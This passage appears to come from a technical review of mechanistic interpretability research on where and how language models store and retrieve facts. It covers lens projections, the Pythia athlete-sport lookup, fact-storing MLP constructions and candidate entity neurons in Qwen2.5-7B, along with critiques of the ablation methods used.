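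Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, used the same kind of projection but found a sudden change. Gao gave Qwen2.5 7B the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and recorded the first layer at which the correct answer's first token was among the ten most likely next tokens. For 85.9% of the questions, this did not happen before the last layer. The tuned lens gave almost the same figure, 85.7%. Gao concluded that factual knowledge "crystallizes" in the final layers rather than emerging gradually. The share varied widely between models, from about 27% of answers in Mistral 7B to 93.4% in Pythia 6.9B.

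The 85.9% combines answers that appeared only in the last layer with answers that never appeared. Gao did not limit the test to questions the model could answer, and in a multiple-choice version the model chose the correct answer only 22% of the time, so many of the missing answers may be ones the model would never have given. Gao also tracked the prediction of the next word rather than the subject's vector. In the three-step account, attention extracts the answer only in the upper layers, so the answer should appear late in that prediction. The result is therefore compatible with gradual enrichment at the subject.

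*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used the model itself, rather than projection, to decode a subject's vector. It copied the vector from one text into another prompt, such as "The largest city in x", where the vector replaced the x. The model then continued the new prompt without access to the original text.

Averaged over the layers from which Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector, this method recovered a country's currency in GPT-J in 51% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a trained linear classifier. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tried inserting the vector at every layer and counted a success if any layer worked. But the method also did better than the classifier in early layers, where projection mostly fails. As they point out, the early vector may not explicitly contain the currency, since the layers after the insertion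 can still add it. It must still identify the country well enough for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

They used a similar prompt to make Vicuna 13B describe whatever the vector stood for. With vectors from layers 1 and 2 of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layers 4 and 5 it described a royal title, and with layer 6 it described Diana. Across 400 subjects, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers. This model therefore takes several layers to recognize a long name, as attention gathers the name's parts. This gradual detokenization doesn't show whether the model then adds attributes gradually or all at once.

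### Several mechanisms that add up to one answer

Later work has revised the third step of the account, in which attention picks out only the attribute that matches the relation. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. Because the final vector is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed directly to a word's score. They also split each head's contribution by the words it came from.

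Some attention heads attend mainly to the subject and promote its attributes even when the question is about something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promoted "basketball". Relation heads attend mainly to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote answers of the right type.

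For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject raises the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation raises the scores of countries such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" scores highest because both raise its score. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 that adds 1 if a number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, so 6 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 score −0.5.

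Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. They found similar mechanisms in a brief check of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their result also affects how to interpret injection experiments, because the relation in "The mother tongue of X is" already promotes languages in general. A supposed Merkel neuron may therefore need to promote "German" only slightly for the model to choose it.

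The MLPs at the last position may contribute more to retrieval than this suggests. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers and found that attention mainly copies the subject itself to the last position, where MLPs use it to promote the answers. In the prompts of Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, the MLPs' direct contribution hardly depended on the subject. The two findings come from different tasks, so both may be right. If MLPs at the last position do look up answers, part of the retrieval happens outside the last subject token, the position most experiments focus on.

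### Relation before entity

The attention knockouts showed that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how many layers apart they arrive in four newer models by patching vectors at that position. To test the relation, Agarwal took the vector from "The official language of France is", put it into "The capital of France is", and checked whether the model answered "French". To test the entity, he patched in the vector from "The capital of Japan is" instead and checked for "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer, and the table gives the layer at which the success rate first exceeded 40% and stayed above it at the next layer tested.

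| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers for thresholds between 20% and 50%, but the relation always came first. All the prompts mentioned the relation before the entity, which might have contributed to this order, although Geva and colleagues had found the same order in both kinds of prompt.

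Agarwal also tested replacing the vector at the entity's own position. In early layers, this changed the answer to the new entity's in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last position did so in only about 2.4%. In late layers, the pattern reversed. Agarwal concluded that the information is present early, but the entity takes effect late because the model moves the information late.

The patch's success in early layers is weak evidence about attributes, however. Before the first layer, the vector for "France" is only the word's embedding, so replacing it with the one for "Japan" is like typing a different word. The point where the patch stops working is more informative. In Llama 3.2 3B, this happens at around layers 18 to 20 of 28. Until then, the model can still use changes to the subject's vector, so more than half of its layers are available for enrichment, though enrichment may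 not take that many.

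## Testing a one-step lookup of athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

Removing ten layers at once can show that a model depends on those layers, but not whether their neurons work in parallel or build on one another's output. Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind examined this neuron by neuron in their 2023 posts on factual recall. They studied one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could correctly name the sport of many athletes.

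Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then gave the same sentence about another athlete with the sport missing. The athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example favoured none of the possible answers. From a larger list, the team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This threshold removed many lucky guesses, but probably not all.

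### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

The team first looked for the step that extracts the sport. The most important component was an attention head in layer 16, which mostly attends to the last token of the name. They built a linear classifier, with no training, from this head's weights and the model's weights for the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". When this classifier replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

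The same classifier could identify the sport much earlier. It was right for about 90% of athletes after layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. It also worked fairly well when the prompt contained only a name, without the example or question. The model therefore looks up the sport whenever it processes the name.

The team then tested which attention layers the lookup needs. Ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1, the first two layers, severely damaged it, but mean-ablating all attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm. The first two attention layers therefore combine the parts of the name, and MLPs do most of the remaining computation. With both simplifications, the classifier reached 85% after layer 6 and 94% when the team included more MLP layers.

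For athletes whose first name and surname are each one token, the first two layers could be simplified to a sum of two vectors, one from a table of first names and one from a table of surnames. MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, then turned this sum into a vector from which the classifier could identify the sport. This reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

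The choice of layer 6 as the endpoint was partly arbitrary. The team wrote that almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, since accuracy rose fairly continuously, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They also left out MLP 1, which lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer receive the same input, so MLP 0 responds to a single token and MLP 1 is the first that could recognize a whole name. If a neuron in MLP 1 did recognize whole names, the tests below would miss it. The team found that MLP 1 helps the model detect that a name belongs to an athlete but contributes little to determining the sport.

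### Why the lookup needs a logical AND

A linear function can't solve this task in general. Suppose s is a linear score for "plays basketball". Because the input is a sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, the score is a sum too, and

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

Both sides contain the same four name parts. If the two real players score highly, at least one of the invented players must score as highly as the real players' average. To avoid this, the model must compute a logical AND of first name and surname. In an MLP, this has to come from the non-linear activation function, which in Pythia is GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

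Some athletes' sports can be predicted from their names without an AND. A classifier trained only on the summed vectors chose the correct sport for about half of new names, compared with a third by chance.

### The two hypotheses

The simplest solution would be one neuron for each athlete, but this would be an expensive way to store everything a model knows. Under superposition, each neuron instead takes part in recognizing many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. One neuron might compute

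(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan)

The neuron responds to both players and promotes facts about both. It also responds wrongly to "Tim Jordan". But if each of Michael Jordan's other neurons pairs him with a different athlete, their contributions to his facts add up, while the unwanted contributions are spread over many other facts.

The team called this hypothesis single-step detokenization. Under it, every neuron takes its input directly from the tokens of the name and contributes directly to the facts, so a single MLP layer could perform the whole lookup. This is a distributed form of compact retrieval because the lookup takes one step but uses many neurons. In the extreme case, athletes would share no neurons and each would have an entity cell.

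The alternative is the two-stage hash and lookup process described earlier. In this process, early layers give each name a vector nearly perpendicular to every other name's, which removes the misleading similarity between Michael Jordan and Michael Smith. Later neurons can then respond to groups of these vectors, for example one neuron to all basketball players and another to everyone who played for a Chicago team.

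| | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between MLP layers | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Neurons for different facts about one athlete | The same | Can differ |
| Neurons that write the sport | Compute the AND themselves | Use an AND from earlier layers |
| When a probe can read the sport | From the first MLP layer | Only when the lookup begins |
| Early processing of unknown names | Different from known names | The same as for known names |

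The team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form to get clear predictions, and did not expect either to be exactly right.

### Evidence against a single step

To test whether the layers work in parallel, Google DeepMind cut the connections between pairs of MLPs by replacing the earlier MLP's contribution to the later one's input with its average over many athletes. They left the earlier MLP's contribution to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, contrary to the single-step hypothesis, especially when the earlier MLP was MLP 2. The drop was clearer in the loss than in accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes.

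This result rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. MLP 2 might do something uninformative to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have adapted to that during training. Cutting the connection would then hurt the model's performance even if MLP 2 did not identify any athletes.

A second test used nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. The team mean ablated the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time at the "Jordan" token and recorded how the log probability of each correct answer changed. Under the single-step hypothesis, each neuron should have a similar effect on every fact, but the correlations between facts were very low. The exception was a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

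This is the most direct evidence in the posts against an entity cell, since removing such a cell should have damaged all nine facts. But it covers only one athlete in one model, and the reduced model leaves out MLP 1. Other neurons might also have compensated for the removed one.

The third test asked which neurons compute the AND. For any quantity E in the model, such as a neuron's activation, the team defined the non-linear excess for Michael Jordan as

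excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

The last three terms are averages over combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. The excess is zero if the quantity is just the sum of the two tokens' separate effects, and positive if it is an AND of the two tokens.

The AND neuron described earlier, here ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), shows how this works:

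| Name | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. Afterwards it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so this neuron created the AND. If the excess had already been 1 before the ReLU, the neuron would only have passed on an AND computed in an earlier layer.

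For each athlete, the team added up the excess that neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 created themselves, weighted by each neuron's direct effect on the extracting head. They then divided this sum by the total excess that reached the classifier through that head. If detokenization happened in a single step, the ratio would be near 1, but the median was about 0.23. Most of the AND therefore seems to involve an intermediate result that one MLP computes and a later one uses.

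The team warned against relying too heavily on this figure, because it combines several subtractions and depends on subjective choices. For example, they counted only neurons whose excess increased, and they treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero. None of the other choices they tried brought the ratio close to 1.

### Evidence for and against hash and lookup

If the early layers did pure hashing, a probe couldn't read the sport until the lookup began. To check this, the team trained a probe after each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from the start, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers already make the sport easier to read, so they can't be scrambling names without regard to the facts stored in the model. But the jump suggests that layer 5 contributes more to the lookup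 than the layers before it.

Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. The unknown names recombined the athletes' first names and surnames, so the difference didn't come from unfamiliar tokens. A pure hash would not produce this difference. It appeared even in MLP 1, so some neurons there evidently respond to familiar combinations.

One prediction of hashing did hold. If an MLP were linear, the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these midpoints and divided it by the distance obtained with unrelated unknown names in place of the swapped ones. A result of 0 means the linear structure is intact, and 1 means it is gone.

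Most MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 after the team randomly shuffled the MLPs' weights and biases. Training has therefore made these layers better at separating names that share a token. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. These results fit hashing, but an MLP that looked up facts directly would also break the linear structure.

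The team was left with a mixed hypothesis, in which early layers separate names and begin to add information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. They found this plausible but very hard to refute, because it allows almost any division of work between layers.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, stood out. It was generally more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with a ROC AUC of 89.3%. This means that if we pick a baseball player and another athlete at random, there is an 89.3% chance that the neuron is more active for the baseball player.

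Mean ablation of this neuron raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Zero ablation raised the loss to 0.559, or a typical probability of about 57%. The neuron clearly matters, but the size of its effect depends heavily on what replaces its activation.

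This neuron responds to a whole class of athletes and supplies one attribute they share, so it is not an entity cell and can't identify which baseball player the prompt is about. It also responded to text that wasn't about baseball. In news articles it responded to some other sports, such as cricket, and on Wikipedia it responded to "External" in "External Links".

The neuron partly amplifies information already present in the residual stream. Its input and output vectors are similar (cosine similarity 0.456), so it responds more strongly when the stream already points towards baseball. But even with the most obvious baseball directions removed from its input vector, the neuron still separated baseball players from others with a ROC AUC of 83%. It may therefore also look up individual players, or respond to a less obvious representation of baseball from an earlier layer.

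The researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by removing from each athlete's vector the component in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still had a ROC AUC of about 60% on what remained. This at first seemed to show that it used information specific to each player, but the researchers later realized that the procedure might not remove all shared information. If every baseball player's vector is a common direction plus a lot of noise, the span of the others may not fully contain that direction.

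### What the team could not reverse-engineer

The team knew which layers looked up the sport but could not explain how those layers' weights did it. They also could not explain what the intermediate vectors represented or why particular neurons responded to particular sets of athletes. They considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

In a later post, Google DeepMind argued that memorization may have no simpler explanation. An image classifier can detect edges and use them to recognize objects it has never seen, but knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's. On a fixed list of names, each neuron is equivalent to a table of activations, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up many such tables. This description is exact, but it doesn't make the computation easier to understand.

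The argument applies fully only to pure memorization, and some surnames are clues to an athlete's sport. It also doesn't rule out entity cells, but shows only that training doesn't have to produce them. A neuron for Michael Jordan alone would be a table with one non-zero entry, which is easy to interpret.

### How early layers combine tokens

Evidence from ordinary words also suggests that early layers combine tokens, and that they use many neurons together to do it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for neurons in Pythia models that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. It found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International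 Coven".

Superposition can still work because several neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and for its own separate set of other phrases. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and 1 for any phrase in those sets. Two-word phrases suit this scheme because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two at once.

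Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of MLP layers, as their model of superposition predicts. This evidence, like that from their probes, is indirect. It still gives reason for caution when searching for entity cells, because a neuron that looks specific among a few hundred prompts may respond to many other things in other text.

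In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a sign of the same process in names. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to read the current and preceding tokens from a vector. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of subjects such as "Star Wars" and of words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, but not at most other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name or word.

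A linear probe can fail even when the information is still there, since a non-linear transformation could hide it. Not every model shows the same loss, either. In Pythia 2.8B, the DeepMind team found that an athlete's first name remained readable throughout the five MLP layers.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at the last token of a multi-token word comes to represent the whole word. They inserted that vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word and checked whether the model wrote out the full word. In most cases this worked with vectors taken after three to five layers. Llama 2 7B correctly reproduced 77.4% of multi-token words from at least one layer's vector.

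Kaplan and colleagues found that, for 85% of the words they examined, an MLP output promoted the full word before the residual stream did. They concluded that the model retrieves words from its MLP weights, as if from an internal dictionary. They called the dictionary "soft" because several vectors may combine to represent a word and the model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and MLPs. They split words that normally have one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the resulting vector late in the network with the vector for the intact word. They then patched activations from a split that worked into one that didn't. When the two words differed in their first token, patching the attention output of layer 1 in Llama 2 7B closed 53% of the gap. When they differed in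 their second token, patching attention closed only 1%, while patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information from the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second.

They also scaled that MLP's output and found that the match with the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold. They took this as evidence against a discrete lookup. But scaling a lookup's output would also change the residual stream smoothly, so the test is weak evidence about how the MLP produced the vector.

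The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers it took depended on how a model represents word order. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia and Llama, needed one to five layers. Models with a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. Some of the gradual change at the subject in GPT-2 may therefore come from combining tokens rather than adding facts. Busigin and Pinter could not test this on names, because their method requires a single-token version of each name for comparison.

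### How much a single MLP can store

Recent constructions show that a single MLP can store enough facts and compute enough ANDs for a lookup, so if Pythia spreads its lookup over several layers, a general limit on MLPs isn't the reason. In these constructions, researchers choose an MLP's weights so that it stores a given list of facts, rather than examining a trained model. The MLP stores a fact if its output for a key, such as a vector for "France", scores higher with the right answer than with any other.

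The lookup has a minimum size. With F keys and V possible answers, there are V^F possible lists of facts, so specifying one takes F log₂ V bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log V. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) matched this rate for some kinds of vectors, using 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction.

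A simplified example in their companion post, *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, is close to the problem of athletes' names. Suppose that the vocabulary has d tokens, and that a pair of different tokens (i, j) is a vector with 1 at position i, −1 at position j and 0 elsewhere. The layer has one neuron for each token. Neuron p has the activation

cₚ = ReLU(xₚ) × (aₚ · x)

where xₚ is the input's value at position p and aₚ is a list of weights, one per token. For "Michael Jordan", only the "Michael" neuron passes the ReLU, since the value at "Jordan" is −1. If its weight for "Jordan" is −h and its weight for "Michael" is 0, its activation is 0 − (−h) = h. The number h can be chosen separately for every pair.

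With 1,000 tokens, this takes 1,000 neurons and handles 999,000 ordered pairs in one layer. The "Michael" neuron is active for everyone called Michael, and its many weights distinguish Jordan from Duncan. A single layer can therefore do the lookup without entity cells, that is, without any neuron dedicated to a particular person.

This layer produces only one number for each pair. The full construction produces a short list of numbers that serves as a compressed code for the answer, and a final matrix expands this code into a full output vector. The code can be short because the output only has to make the right answer score highest, not reproduce its vector exactly.

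Storing facts in an isolated MLP is easier than using them in a transformer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues reported over 99% recall in a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. To achieve this, they removed the residual connections and fixed some of the attention weights, because the transformer could otherwise bypass the MLP or store the facts elsewhere. They also found that spacing the output vectors further apart let the MLP store more facts but made it harder for the transformer to use them.

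Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, traced part of the difficulty to attention, which gives the MLP a slightly inaccurate key. The right answer must therefore win by a clear margin. In their basic construction, the output for a new key z is approximately a sum over all the stored facts,

output(z) ≈ v₁(k₁ · z)² + v₂(k₂ · z)² + … + v_F(k_F · z)²

where kᵢ is the key of fact i and vᵢ its answer.

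Squaring the match scores lets the layer compute an AND of first and last name. For example, a layer might store only "Michael Jordan plays basketball" and "Tim Duncan plays basketball", with each key the sum of two perpendicular name vectors, scaled to length 1. Michael Jordan scores 1 against his own key and 0 against Tim Duncan's, for a total of 1. The invented Michael Duncan scores ½ against each key, which would also total 1 without squaring, so the layer couldn't distinguish him from a real player. Squaring lowers his total to ¼ + ¼ = ½.

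For evenly spread vectors, this construction stores F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F and distributes each fact over all the neurons in the layer. Garcia and colleagues point out that memory models in which individual neurons hold facts use parameters less efficiently. A version that fits its weights to the data needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, but still about 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained in the usual way.

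These results come from small artificial systems, and Garcia and colleagues have not yet extended their analysis to pretrained language models. But the results show that neither the AND nor the storage of many facts requires several layers. A large model will still need many MLPs to store all its facts, but it could in principle store all those about Michael Jordan in one. The dependence between MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B therefore results from how that model was trained, and another model might have learned to do the lookup in one step.

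## Single neurons that give access to entities in Qwen2.5-7B

Yona and colleagues searched seven models for entity cells, the most compact form a one-step lookup could take. They found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba.

They chose the name by analogy with the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) traces the idea to a mocking lecture that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. In Lettvin's story, a surgeon erases all of a patient's memory of their mother by deleting the brain cell that codes for her, then starts looking for grandmother cells.

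Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to facts that may be distributed over many other components, and they say that reliable effects from a single neuron are common but not universal. Their claim is weaker than the strict version of this idea, which would require a neuron that responds to one entity alone and without which the model can recall nothing about that entity.

### Ranking half a million neurons

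Qwen2.5-7B has nearly 19,000 neurons in each layer, more than half a million in total. To find the candidate neuron for Barack Obama, Yona and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last subject token. These prompts vary the property and keep the entity the same, whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of a single fact. A neuron that responds equally to all the prompts is therefore more likely to be tied to Obama than to one fact about him.

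Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. The researchers therefore ran 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and calculated each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ at the last token. An activation a then becomes

z = (a − μ) / σ

so a z of 8 means that the neuron is 8 standard deviations above its usual level. They ranked the neurons by a stability score,

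S = mean(z)² / std(z)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about one entity. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

The score is higher for neurons that activate strongly and consistently for an entity, but it doesn't compare that entity with others. The published list gives 197 different neurons for 200 entities, so no neuron ranks first for all of them, though the score would allow one that responded to every famous name to do so. But the list shows only the top neuron for each entity, so Obama's neuron might still rank second for Trump. It might also respond to many things outside the 200 entities, as Gurnee and colleagues found for neurons that had seemed specific to one phrase.

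### How many prompts the score needs

The paper lists 100 properties for the prompts, from "origin" to "market share", but its settings and its discussion of limitations both give the number of prompts per entity as two. With only two prompts, the two resulting numbers can easily be almost equal by chance.

Suppose one neuron has z-values of 8 and 10 on two prompts. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so S = 81. Another neuron responds much more weakly, with values of 3.00 and 3.01. Its mean is 3.005 and its standard deviation is 0.005, so S is about 1,806. The weaker neuron scores higher because its two values happen to be close together.

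Among half a million neurons, many such accidents would occur. If both z-values were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a neuron would have about a 0.7% chance of scoring above 81, so more than 3,000 meaningless neurons would rank ahead of the one with values of 8 and 10. With 100 prompts the problem disappears, because a random neuron would score around 0.01.

The results suggest that most of the candidates are not accidents, even though the researchers used only two prompts. If the candidates were random, they would be spread evenly over the layers, with about 21% in the first six, but 99% are there. Yona and colleagues also repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. The further training changed the model's weights, and even a small change would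 probably alter which neuron came first if two had scored 3.00 and 3.01 by chance.

### Why the candidates are in early layers

Yona and colleagues used 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database. They chose countries, cities and famous people first, then added the most popular remaining subjects, many of them films. For 198 of the 200, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The exceptions were "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27), titles that are also common English words.

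The researchers point out that nothing in the architecture forces this result, but the score itself probably favours early layers. In the first few layers, attention has moved little information from "the origin of" or "the role of" into the vector at "Obama". Most neurons there will therefore respond similarly to both prompts, which makes the standard deviation small and the score high. A neuron in layer 15 could be just as specific to Obama but score lower because its activation also depends on the property in the prompt.

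This bias can't fully explain the concentration in early layers, because the same score gives broader and deeper distributions in the four models from other families. Still, the 99% figure is weaker evidence for early entity cells than it appears, and the case for them depends mainly on what happens when the researchers change the neurons' activations.

### Suppressing the Obama neuron

The candidate neuron for Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1, which changes nothing, to −3. They tracked the log probability of correct answers about Obama on a scale where 1 is normal recall. Their baseline for no knowledge was the log probability when unfamiliar names replaced Obama's.

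At a factor of −3, the score for Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Because the scale is logarithmic, the loss is larger than it looks. If an answer had a probability of 50% for Obama and 1% for an unfamiliar name, a score of 0.123 would correspond to a probability of about 1.6%.

The researchers then tested all 200 candidates this way. They called a neuron trustworthy if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without disrupting the model in general, and 131 neurons passed. The table shows how they are distributed across layers, counted from the published list.

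| Layer | Candidates | Pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 59 | 41 |
| 2 | 62 | 43 |
| 3 | 35 | 26 |
| 4 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 |

The filter also checks that a neuron is in an early layer, which may be why the two late candidates failed. But all 16 candidates in layer 0 failed too, including the top neurons for George W. Bush, Gautama Buddha and the film "It". An MLP in layer 0 follows only one attention layer, so its neurons may mostly respond to the final token of a name, such as "Bush", which appears in many other people's names. If so, a very stable response at the name doesn't by itself make a neuron important for recall.

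### What negative ablation can show

Negative ablation can exaggerate a neuron's importance, so this result may not show that the neurons are necessary, as Yona and colleagues say it does. Suppose five neurons each add one unit of a direction that identifies Obama. Deleting one neuron leaves four units, and recall might hardly suffer. Multiplying its activation by −3 instead leaves 4 − 3 = 1 unit, because the neuron now cancels three of the units the others add. Negative ablation could therefore prevent recall even if Obama's identity were distributed over many neurons.

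Another problem is that multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 produces values the model has never had to process. Even setting a neuron to zero can take it outside its natural range and lower performance for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching instead of zero ablation. A factor of −3 takes a strongly active neuron further from its usual range than zero would.

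The comparison with Trump rules out general damage to the model, but it may not test whether the Obama neuron's output affects only facts about Obama. If the neuron is nearly inactive when the prompt is about Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing, and the control shows only that the neuron responds more to Obama than to Trump. A stricter control would set the neuron in the Trump prompt to the same large negative value it is given in the Obama prompt. If the model then forgot facts about Trump as well, the neuron's output would be disruptive in general.

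Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that ablation can be misleading. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, these neurons seemed to hold knowledge about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answers. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they could not have indicated which country the question was about.

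Entity cells are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because nearly every entity has a different one. But patching the Obama neuron with its activation from a prompt about Trump would be a better test of necessity than negative ablation.

The large-scale tests are also limited because they used only two questions for each entity. No test of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B is comparable to Google DeepMind's test of nine facts about Michael Jordan.

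### Switching a neuron on

The injection experiments are the stronger evidence. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and tried to make the model answer as if X were Obama.

They first set the model's hidden vector at the X to an average over many entities in the neuron's layer. This makes the model treat the X as some entity without specifying which. They then set the chosen neuron's activation to

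a = m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's average activation over entities, v is its activation when the prompt names the right entity, and α is the strength of the injection. With α = 1, the neuron has the activation it would have if the name were there. Larger values exaggerate the difference. If m were 0.5 and v were 4.5, a strength of 200 would give an activation of 800.5.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They limited the main test to questions the model answered correctly with the name present.

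| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Entities searched | 200 |
| Entities whose neuron passes the ablation filter | 131 |
| Questions about these entities | 262 |
| Questions answered correctly with the name present | 109 |
| Answered after injecting the right neuron | 63.3% of the 109 |
| Answered with the average entity alone | 1.8% of the 109 |
| Answered after injecting another entity's neuron | 1.8% of the 109 |

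The two controls are important because the relation alone promotes answers of the right type. The question and the average entity together succeeded in only about two of the 109 cases, as did another entity's neuron, whereas the correct entity's neuron succeeded in about 69. That neuron must therefore supply information about which entity the question is about.

One neuron was also nearly as effective as several. Of the 79 entities in this test, 41 passed with only the top neuron and 42 with the top five. If access to the other entities depended on a few high-scoring neurons together, using five should have helped more. For those entities, either the right neurons don't score highly or the model needs a broader pattern of activity.

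Of the 200 entities, 41 passed every step with a single neuron. Not all of the other 159 are counterexamples. For 69 of them, the neuron failed the ablation filter, and for another 52, the model couldn't answer either question about the entity even with the name present. For the remaining 38, the neuron passed the filter and the model could answer at least one question with the name present, but injecting the neuron didn't work.

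### How far injection supports compact retrieval

Starting from an average entity is much easier than building a representation from nothing. The average vector can already encode that X is something famous, so the neuron only has to indicate which famous thing. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as moving an existing entity representation in a particular direction. The test shows that one neuron can select an entity once the rest of the vector is in place, a narrower result than one neuron producing the whole representation.

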